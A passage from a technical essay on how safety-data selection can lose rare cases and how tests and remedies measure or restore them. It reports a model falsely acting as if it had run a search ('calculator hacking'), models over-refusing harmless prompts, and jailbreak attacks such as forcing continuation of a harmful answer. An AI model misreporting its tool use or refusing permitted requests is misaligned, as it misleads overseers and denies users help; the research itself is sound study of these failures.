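| All other categories | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Before safety training, the models gave harmful answers to about 85% of the test requests on average, so even ordinary DPO seems to have taught them a good deal about the less common categories. Staged-Competence cut the remaining harmful answers by about three quarters in both the rare and the common categories. The rate of harmful answers fell by more percentage points in the rare categories because it started higher, and it was still about 1.7 times the rate in the common ones.

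This is good evidence against the third premise for recognisable kinds of harm, but the rare cases here are less rare than in the overdose example. Each model trained on about 7,400 pairs, so the 2.1% share for malware is roughly 155 pairs. A kind of harm with a 0.05% share would have about four. Kumar and colleagues didn't remove any category entirely, so we can't tell how much of the model's behaviour on malware came from those 155 pairs and how much from the rest.

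The models also had an advantage because they were versions of released models with the built-in refusals removed. They may have kept some ability to recognise harmful requests, in which case the new training only had to reconnect that ability to a refusal. When the researchers started from the original releases instead, the rate of harmful answers was at most 6.7% on every benchmark with either method.

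In single runs of Staged-Competence on Qwen3 8B, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 4% with all the training data to 16% with three quarters and 46% with half. For Llama 3 8B, halving the data made almost no difference. The cuts were random within each level of difficulty, so the mix of topics should have stayed roughly the same. The smaller sets probably also meant fewer training steps, which may explain part of the increase for Qwen3 8B.

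### Weights that several kinds of harm share

If a model produces different kinds of harmful answer in the same way, training against one kind could plausibly suppress the others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such overlap in the weights themselves. They gave each weight $W$ the score

$$I = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

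where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that were important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

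The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that disabled their refusals, and lost little general ability. Weights that the researchers found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the source and the test category, so shared prompts can't explain this reduction. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while a set for trivia questions barely overlapped with either.

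The separation was clearest in models that had been through alignment training. In one series of checkpoints, the effect depended mostly on refusals until the preference-training stage. The researchers conclude that alignment training concentrates the mechanisms that produce harmful answers in a smaller and more distinct part of the model.

Orgad and colleagues showed that models need some of the same weights to produce various kinds of harmful answer, which fits the spread of safety across topics in Kumar and colleagues' results. This evidence is indirect, because they did not train a model to refuse one kind of request and then test it on another. They also found that refusing and producing harmful text depend on largely different weights, so a finding about producing it may not apply to refusing.

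Removing those weights also made models refuse harmless questions about personal finance more often. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, and removing weights linked to one such domain often reduced the damage from fine-tuning on another. A developer who lets a few harmful examples through in one category may therefore weaken the model in others.

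### A new form

Early work on open models found that a model needs little safety data to handle common harms, but that the form of the data matters. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. Without these examples, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the total, made responses much less harmful without lowering scores on general benchmarks.

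The researchers made the safety examples by rewriting a collection of questions as instructions. For example, they turned a question about how to break into a house into "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." When they trained on the original questions instead, the model complied with harmful instructions more often, even though the topics were the same and only the grammar differed. Similarly, a model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but then wrote an argument for the same claim when told to.

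Current models are much less sensitive to wording, but disguised requests still succeed more often than plain ones. After Staged-Competence training, five kinds of attack succeeded 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% after ordinary DPO. The 20.9% average is about twice the 9.9% rate for direct requests. One of the five attacks forces the model to continue from the opening words of a harmful answer.

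Translating a request also gives it a new form. The translation experiment by Kazdan and colleagues suggests that refusals learned in English transfer better to other languages in more capable models. But the experiment used Chinese, French and German, which have plenty of training text. Transfer could be much weaker for languages that have little.

A selector that keeps every topic can therefore still do damage by removing unusual wording. For example, if the quality filter scores well-formed questions higher, a developer might keep 50 messages about overdoses but lose all those written in slang or broken English.

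### A new judgement

The third premise is strongest when a message needs a different response from similar messages. A model can wrongly respond to it as it would to the similar ones, treating a harmless message as dangerous or a dangerous one as harmless.

Bianchi and colleagues found the first problem in their most heavily trained model, which responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest after training on 2,000 safety examples. They suspected that the training data contained too few prompts of this sort. By contrast, the models in the Staged-Competence study refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, even though their preference training concentrated on harmful requests. They probably learned to recognise harmless prompts in earlier training. If a released model already handles harmless requests that contain frightening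 words, a developer may not need to include many of them in each new dataset.

There is much less evidence that models learn to spot danger in messages that look ordinary. The highest rate of harmful answers after Staged-Competence was 32.1%, in the category of prompts that were not clearly harmful. That category made up 10.6% of the training data, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The rates for professional advice and political campaigning were also high, while the models gave no harmful answers in the rarest category, child sexual abuse. Whether a case calls for a difficult judgement seems to matter more than how often its topic appears. The judge model may also be less reliable on unclear cases, which would make their figures less certain.

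Detectors have shown a similar weakness when nearly all their training data is safe. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to get language models to identify malicious sequences of computer commands. Most of their methods received unlabelled examples, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them scored above 0.75.

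The one method that did better used none of the command data. It learned to separate true statements from false ones using labelled comparisons of numbers, and was then applied to judging whether commands were suspicious. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model evidently contained usable information about what makes a command suspicious, and simple training on an unrelated subject was enough to extract it.

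Imbalance wasn't always harmful either. On school mathematics problems, two of the methods did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, but worse with only right ones. These experiments test detectors that work without task labels, whereas a developer doing safety training normally has labels. They show that plenty of normal examples may not teach a model what an abnormal one looks like, but not that a language model trained on 99% safe requests would fail on the other 1%.

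The overdose message is harder still, because the user hasn't asked for anything dangerous. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful text, and the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified help produce such text. A model that gives thorough advice about the carpet and ignores the pills has written nothing harmful, so successful refusal training or the identification of those weights gives little reason to expect a better answer.

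## Whether tests reveal the missing cases

A developer could correct a model that advises on the carpet and ignores the pills, but only after noticing the problem. The fourth premise is that ordinary tests don't reveal it. That is largely true of an average score on a random sample, but a good test for a kind of case that somebody has already identified will usually reveal the problem.

### What an average leaves out

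Suppose overdose messages make up 0.05% of real use, and a model fails on every one because a selector removed them from its training data. Its overall accuracy drops by 0.05 percentage points, say from 90% to 89.95%. A random test of 2,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no overdose messages. If it contains one, the failure lowers the score by 0.05 points, while the random choice of messages typically shifts the score by about 0.7 points in either direction.

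Rare failures add up in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures.

### The rule of three

Even a test with no failures limits how common failures can be. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

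$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study that reported no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. By the same rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%.

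The bound applies to the whole mix of messages. A random sample of 1,000 messages has only about a 40% chance of including an overdose message, so it provides almost no evidence about how the model handles overdoses. If the developer collects 60 varied overdose messages and the model handles all of them well, its failure rate on overdoses is probably below 5%. That would mean at most about 24 such failures in a million uses. The developer would need about 120,000 random messages to establish the same limit.

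The 60 messages have to differ in more than wording, since 60 rewordings of one message are closer to a single test. Failures can also cluster unexpectedly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes tests made by filling problem templates with different names and numbers. Changing the names made little difference, but the errors were concentrated at a few values of certain numbers.

### One message, many answers

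Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

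The wording of a request also affected how likely a harmful answer was. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test that words each rare case one way and samples one answer could easily miss failures like these.

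### Forecasting from near misses

A developer can learn something from these small probabilities even if no test has failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict the worst case among many more queries than they test. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
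2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

The line gives the extreme quantiles, meaning the score $\psi_n$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds:

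$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the worst score rises with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many but not all distributions, the far tail is close to a straight line on this plot.

In an invented example, the line passes through a probability of one in a million for the tenth-highest of 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 for the highest. Extending it gives:

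| How rare the query is | Chance of failure per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, they would almost certainly see no failures. But they should expect 100,000 queries to include one where the model fails about once in 60 answers.

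Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk, and across all test sizes 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure covers the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

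### A test set with the same gap

The rule of three and the forecast both assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. A developer breaks the assumption by holding out part of the selected data as a test set, or by running the test queries through the same filter as the training data.

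Suppose again that overdose messages make up 0.05% of use and that the model mishandles 40% of them, or 200 failures per million uses. The filter has removed every overdose message from the test set, and the model passes all 100,000 remaining tests. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 failures per million, less than a sixth of the true rate. A larger test set with the same gap would lower the bound further and make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

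Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) proved in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the straight-line forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast can also fail on real prompts when no filter is applied. On user prompts marked as toxic, it underpredicted the highest chance of an offensive opening word for all eleven models tested.

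They also show that two distributions can be very close by standard measures, including a form of the transport distance that some selectors minimise, and still have worst cases that differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't take a close overall match as evidence that the tails match.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate, which cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. But their training prompts included the rare attacks, so a developer whose data has lost such cases could not expect the same benefit.

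### Measuring a failure that somebody has named

If a developer knows which message and which failure to look for, sampling answers at random is a slow way to measure the failure rate. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weight those answers to estimate the original model's failure rate. The method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

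Reichherzer and colleagues developed a method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, so direct testing couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Their method chooses each token $u$ with probability

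$$p_\alpha(u) \;\propto\; p_M(u)\left(\frac{p_M(u)}{p_N(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $M$ is the original model and $N$ the fine-tuned one. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 0$ the original. Higher values push further away from what the fine-tuning taught, until failures become common. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The token probabilities in those failures show how quickly the failure rate falls as $\alpha$ decreases, which allows an extrapolation back to both models.

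In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Each estimate needed at most about 1,000 labelled runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. A developer could use the method to estimate the failure rate after fine-tuning on the full pool and again after fine-tuning on the selected data.

An estimate of zero from a rare-event method does not prove that a model is safe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on small models, for events with known probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero. Another method tended to overestimate and ranked best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release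 would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

### Rates in real use

In June 2026, OpenAI published rates for rare failures in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the researchers took recent conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

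| Kind of misbehaviour | Forecast | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

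If 3.7 in every 100,000 replies are self-harm failures, a random test of 1,000 replies has less than a 4% chance of including one. A developer would need to test about 81,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Targeted tests can miss failures too. OpenAI also keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a 0.0% failure rate on the extremism prompts in this set, although the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7.

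However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The sample also excluded temporary chats and conversations with attachments. People may well prefer temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, in which case the test set would miss many of those questions.

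### Checking the data

A developer can look for missing cases before training by counting each kind of example before and after selection. Such counts showed the deleted image classes in the DRoP experiments and the changed share of refusals in the study by Zeng and colleagues.

Small counts are noisy. If random choice would keep 5 of 500 overdose messages on average, a selector that kept 3 might be biased, or the difference might be due to chance. When the selector gives each example a known probability of selection, the developer can add up those probabilities over all 500 messages to get the expected number kept, which is free of this noise. When the selector keeps the top scorers, the developer can check how many of the 500 fall just below the cutoff and how many fall far below it.

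Labelling errors cause more trouble. Suppose a pool of a million messages contains 500 about overdoses, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag about 10,450 messages, only 450 of them really about overdoses. A random 1% of the pool would contain about 104 flagged messages. If a selector removed every real overdose message but sampled the rest at random, its selection would still contain about 100, a difference too small to notice.

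The developer therefore has to read some of the discarded examples. A random sample of 1,000 is too small, because even if it contained no valuable cases, there could still be almost 3,000 among the 990,000 discards. Reading the discards that the classifier flagged works much better. If the selector had removed every overdose message, about four in every 100 flagged discards would be real overdose messages.

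The finished model should be tested on cases that come from outside the selector's target sample and have not passed through the training filter. Doctors, crisis counsellors and records of past incidents are plausible sources. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, caution that hand-written prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Public conversations can supplement them, but when Williams and colleagues replayed chats from the public WildChat collection, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

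Such a test can be small. Suppose losing the overdose messages raised a model's failure rate on them from 20% to 40%. A developer could use about 80 varied overdose messages to compare models trained with and without selection, and would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A random sample of real use would need about 160,000 messages to include that many. But the developer has to think of overdoses first. If nobody has thought of a kind of case, it will be found only if someone happens to notice it while reading real conversations.

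## Ways to keep rare cases

A developer who finds that overdose messages are missing from the training data can add them back by hand, but it is harder to protect kinds of cases that nobody has checked. The remedies differ mainly in how much the developer must know about those cases beforehand.

| Remedy | What the developer needs beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas and protected sets | Named kinds, and a way to recognise them | Expert time and part of the budget |
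| Mixed target | A broad distribution to mix in | Fewer examples from the main target |
| Coverage with diminishing returns | Features that register the danger | Oddities and errors can get in |
| Oversampling | Correct rare examples in the pool | Memorised repeats and amplified label errors |
| Changes to training | Group labels for some methods, none for others | Extra weight on wrong labels |
| Added or newly written examples | What the model gets wrong | Review of the answers, and over-refusal |

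### Quotas and protected sets

A quota is the minimum number of examples of a named kind that the selector must keep. In the pool of a million examples with 500 overdose messages, a quota of 50 keeps ten times as many of those messages as random choice would on average. It takes up only 0.5% of a budget of 10,000, and it applies even if the developer has chosen the target badly. But setting the same quota for 100 kinds would use half the budget.

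The developer also has to identify the overdose messages. With the imperfect classifier from the earlier example, only about one flagged message in 23 is about an overdose. A selector that filled the floor with 50 flagged messages at random would keep about two overdose messages. Somebody would have to read about 1,160 flagged messages to find 50. The floor also does little to protect smaller groups within the named kind. If 10 of the 500 overdose messages concern a child, a random 50 of the 500 would include none of them about 35% of the time.

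In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested quotas on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and land birds over land. A network trained on these images can learn to judge by the background and then fail on the exceptions. The researchers kept 10% of the images and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With random selection, 4.0% of the kept images were exceptions and worst-group accuracy was 52.3%. Quotas that raised the share of exceptions to 18.8% increased accuracy to 63.7% when they were filled at random. Filling the same quotas with the hardest images gave 52.2%, about the same as random selection without quotas. The DRoP experiments likewise found that keeping a good number of examples from each class is not enough if those examples are chosen by score.

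Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe a safety dataset built with quotas. DT-Guard is a guardrail, a separate model that checks prompts and responses for danger. The researchers started with 1.9 million labelled examples and had a language model relabel them. Where the labels differed, they ran the labelling model three more times. If the three runs agreed on a new label, experts checked it, and if the runs disagreed, the researchers marked the example "borderline" and kept it.

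From the roughly 1.12 million remaining examples, the researchers drew 450,000 safe, 317,134 unsafe and 44,763 borderline ones, close to their intended ratio of 5.5 to 4 to 0.5. They also sampled across nine risk categories so that the most common ones would not dominate the sample. The finished model had 4 billion parameters and an average F1 score of 0.878 (out of 1), against 0.858 for a guardrail twice its size. However, they did not train a version without the quotas, so the improvement may come from other parts of their method. Nine categories are also too few to give most specific dangers their own quota.

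A protected set goes further than a quota by exempting particular examples from every filter. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept all 25,000 patient questions with clinician-reviewed answers, whatever the selector did with the rest of the pool. This is the most reliable way to keep a known case, but any errors in the set also bypass the filters that might have caught them.

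### Mixing the target with a broad distribution

A developer who isn't sure that the target is complete can blend it with something broader:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(x) + \varepsilon\,u(x)$$

Here $p$ is the original target, $u$ is a broad distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the mixture that comes from $u$. If the selector matches the mixture with a budget of $B$ examples, the expected number from kind $k$ is at least $B\,\varepsilon\,u(k)$, even if $p$ contains no examples of that kind.

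The simplest choice for $u$ is the pool itself. Dividing by the pool distribution $q$ gives the new importance weight:

$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \varepsilon$$

Every weight is then at least $\varepsilon$, so every example keeps at least $\varepsilon$ times its chance of being selected at random. Clipping instead limits how large the weights can be.

How much this helps depends on $u$. Suppose again that overdose messages make up 0.05% of the pool but only 0.005% of the target, and that the selector recognises them perfectly.

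| Rule | Expected number kept | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.50 | 61% |
| 10% from the pool | 0.95 | 39% |
| 50% from the pool | 2.75 | 6% |
| 10% spread evenly over 1,000 kinds | 1.45 | 23% |
| 10% spread evenly over 100 kinds | 10.45 | practically zero |
| Floor of 50 | 50 | 0% |

Mixing in 10% from the pool helps little because the pool contains so few overdose messages. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 kinds of messages works much better, but it requires a list of kinds, as a quota does. Clusters of similar prompts could replace the list if overdose messages form their own cluster.

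Mixing in the pool doesn't help if the selector keeps only the highest-scoring examples. The new weight rises whenever $p/q$ rises, so the ranking doesn't change and the same examples fall below the cutoff. The developer would instead have to reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen examples.

Shi and colleagues tested a related mixture in training. Their safety-oriented data combined the protected set with 20,000 selected examples. At each training step, they drew from this data with probability $\rho$ and otherwise from 50,000 unscreened medical answers. The safe rate is the share of answers to risky patient questions that a judge model rated safe.

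| Safety share $\rho$ | Llama 3.1 8B, safe rate | Llama, medical score | Qwen3 8B, safe rate | Qwen3, medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7% | 20.5 | 71.9% | 33.9 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2% | 20.1 | 82.6% | 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

A 25% share of safety-oriented data improved safety only slightly, and the medical score peaked at 50%. However, this data had better answers and did not specifically contain rarer questions. Raising $\rho$ also reduced training on unscreened answers, many of them unsafe. The results suggest that a small $\varepsilon$ may have a small effect, but they don't measure its effect on rare cases.

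### Coverage with diminishing returns

Some selectors need neither a target nor a list of kinds. The selector in *Mind the Tail* describes each image by the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it, such as a beak, a feeder or a hand, and then looks for the set $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_{c} \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\right)$$

where $x_i[c]$ is how strongly feature $c$ appears in example $i$. The inner sum is the support that the chosen set gives to the feature. Because the logarithm flattens out, each addition to a well-supported feature is worth less than the one before.

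Suppose a similar selector for text has already given "household cleaning" a support of 999 and "overdose" none, and that a feature has strength 1 whenever it appears. The gains from adding an ordinary carpet question and the one that mentions the pills are then

$$\log\frac{1001}{1000} \approx 0.001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{1001}{1000} + \log\frac{2}{1} \approx 0.694$$

The message with the pills is worth nearly 700 times as much. Once the set contains nine such messages, a tenth message would add about 0.096, still nearly a hundred times the gain from an ordinary question. But if the features capture only the carpet, the two messages have the same value.

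On its own, this objective also rewards oddities such as corrupted files. The method therefore adds local support:

$$\tilde{x}_i[c] = x_i[c] + \beta \sum_{t:\, i \in N(t)} a_{ti}\, x_t[c]$$

Here $N(t)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of example $t$, $a_{ti}$ is the similarity between $t$ and $i$ (scaled to sum to a fixed total for each $t$), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. An image gets extra credit when it is among the nearest neighbours of other images with the same features, so an isolated image gets none.

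The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for data selected at random and data selected by SDM, the method that matches feature frequencies. Worst-group accuracy with all the data was 80.1%.

| Images kept | Random | SDM | *Mind the Tail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 68.6% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 75.2% | 79.3% |
| 70% | 79.1% | 74.4% | 79.8% |

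Matching helped the worst group at the three smaller budgets, and explicit coverage helped more. At the 10% budget, the coverage method also beat the 63.7% reached by randomly picking the same number of images from each group. On Spawrious, another collection with misleading backgrounds, at least one older selector did slightly better than the coverage method at every budget.

An experiment on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, followed a rare feature from selection through to testing, which comes close to the measurement that alignment data still lacks. Of the 23,929 training images, 160 activated a feature for human hands. A random tenth of the collection kept 20 of them, while the coverage method kept 60. Accuracy on test images with a prominent hand rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it may be better than typical. Hands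 were about 13 times as common in this collection as overdose messages are in the pool of a million.

Giving too much weight to rare features lowered accuracy. When the researchers ranked NABirds images purely by the rarity of their features, the share of rare features rose 8.2-fold, but accuracy was only 33.1%, compared with 35.6% for random choice and 42.9% for the full method. Removing only the local-support term from the full method lowered accuracy to 37.9%.

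That term might also exclude some valid rare cases. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.05 for the specialised collections and 2 for a general one. Alignment data is general too, and a high $\beta$ would favour examples with many close neighbours over an overdose message with none.

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to safety preference data. For each pair, the method takes the difference between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses, then favours a set of pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions. Llama 3.2 3B, trained on 30,000 pairs chosen this way from a pool of 259,000, resisted 96.6% of attempts on average over several kinds of attack, compared with 97.7% after training on all the pairs and 81.1% after random choice. Without the diversity term the figure was 96.1%, so most of the gain came from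 other parts of the score. The term mattered more with 10,000 pairs, where it raised resistance from 90.8% to 95.6%.

Selection took under 24 minutes, far less time than methods that use a large judge model. But these averages don't show which dangers the smaller set missed, and the selector is designed to discount unusual pairs. For features specific to one dataset, it multiplies a pair's score by $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is roughly the number of standard deviations from that dataset's average. A pair three standard deviations away keeps about 1% of its score on those features.

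The same comparison included Selective DPO, which drops the hardest pairs. Its designers had not tested it on harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B trained on its selection gave almost no harmful answers on three attack benchmarks, but refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Dropping hard pairs may have removed examples that help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

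### Oversampling rare examples

Oversampling gives rare examples a larger share of the training data than they have in the target. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Coverage*, tested the idea on self-driving cars. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model describes each driving clip in short statements, such as that a pedestrian is crossing.
2. The method merges statements with the same meaning, so that "stopped" and "stationary" count as one.
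3. It counts how often each statement applies to the test scenes, which gives a target distribution.
4. It adds training clips one at a time, each time choosing the clip that brings the statement frequencies closest to the target.

The fourth step measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The researchers then gave rare statements extra weight with repeat-factor sampling. In its usual form, this method multiplies the weight of an item that appears in a share $f$ of the data by

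$$\max\left(1, \sqrt{t/f}\right)$$

where $t$ is a threshold set by the developer. With $t = 0.1$, an item found in one clip in a thousand gets a factor of 10. With $t = 0.001$, it gets no boost.

| Selection | KL divergence from the target | Driving score on hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 20.15 |
| Matching | 0.15 | 24.42 |
| Matching, $t = 0.001$ | 0.16 | 23.90 |
| Matching, $t = 0.01$ | 0.18 | 25.39 |
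| Matching, $t = 0.1$ | 0.21 | 26.15 |

Matching did much better than random selection. Shifting the selection away from the match toward rare items improved the score further, although the mildest setting lowered it slightly. The strongest setting also beat a hand-selected training set, which scored 24.70. The researchers had built the target from the same difficult scenes used in the test, so the method was already aimed at the cases it was tested on. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't capture extremely rare cases missing from both the test set and the language model's knowledge.

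The merging step would need care with alignment data. The researchers removed details such as the number of pedestrians, because a car should avoid hitting people however many there are. But in a message about pills, whether the person needs an ambulance may depend on how many they took.

Oversampling works best when the pool has many different examples of the rare kind, because the selector can then take more of them. A developer with only ten overdose messages has to repeat the same ten. The model may memorise them, and repeating a message with a wrong label reinforces the error. In that case, it makes sense to collect or write new examples before oversampling.

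### Changing the training instead of the data

A developer can also leave the data alone and change what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues assembled the Waterbirds photographs in 2020 for their work on group distributionally robust optimization, which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta; x) \mid x \in g\right]$$

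Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $g$ for a group and $\ell$ for the loss. In practice, training gives each group a weight and multiplies it at every step by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant. Suppose overdose messages have a loss of 2, all other messages 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the weight on overdose messages would grow about 20-fold relative to the rest in 20 steps.

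This method needs a group label for every training example, which is more than a quota needs. If a group has the highest loss because many of its labels are wrong, training concentrates on those errors. Like importance weights, the method also loses its effect once a large network has memorised the few examples in a group.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no groups. It records each example's loss before fine-tuning, then at every step skips the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen the most since then. If one example's loss had gone from 2.0 to 0.5 and another's from 0.6 to 0.5, the method would skip the first, because the model has already learned a great deal from it, and keep training on the second.

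The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on mathematics and programming data, using either TailSFT or ordinary fine-tuning. In 15 of 18 settings, TailSFT raised the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct. The largest increase was from 24.2% to 41.0%, on a test of predicting a program's output. Results for a single answer were mixed, but after reinforcement learning, the models that started from TailSFT had higher single-answer accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

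In a safety-critical case, the outcome usually depends on a single response. A model that responds correctly to an overdose message only 20% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one correct response in 16 attempts, but the user sees only one attempt. The later gains came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and emergency advice is seldom checkable in this way.

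"Tail" in this work means responses that the model doesn't yet produce readily, whatever their subject. Wrongly labelled examples may also be hard to learn, so TailSFT could keep training on them while skipping good ones. It also can't recover an example that a selector has already deleted.

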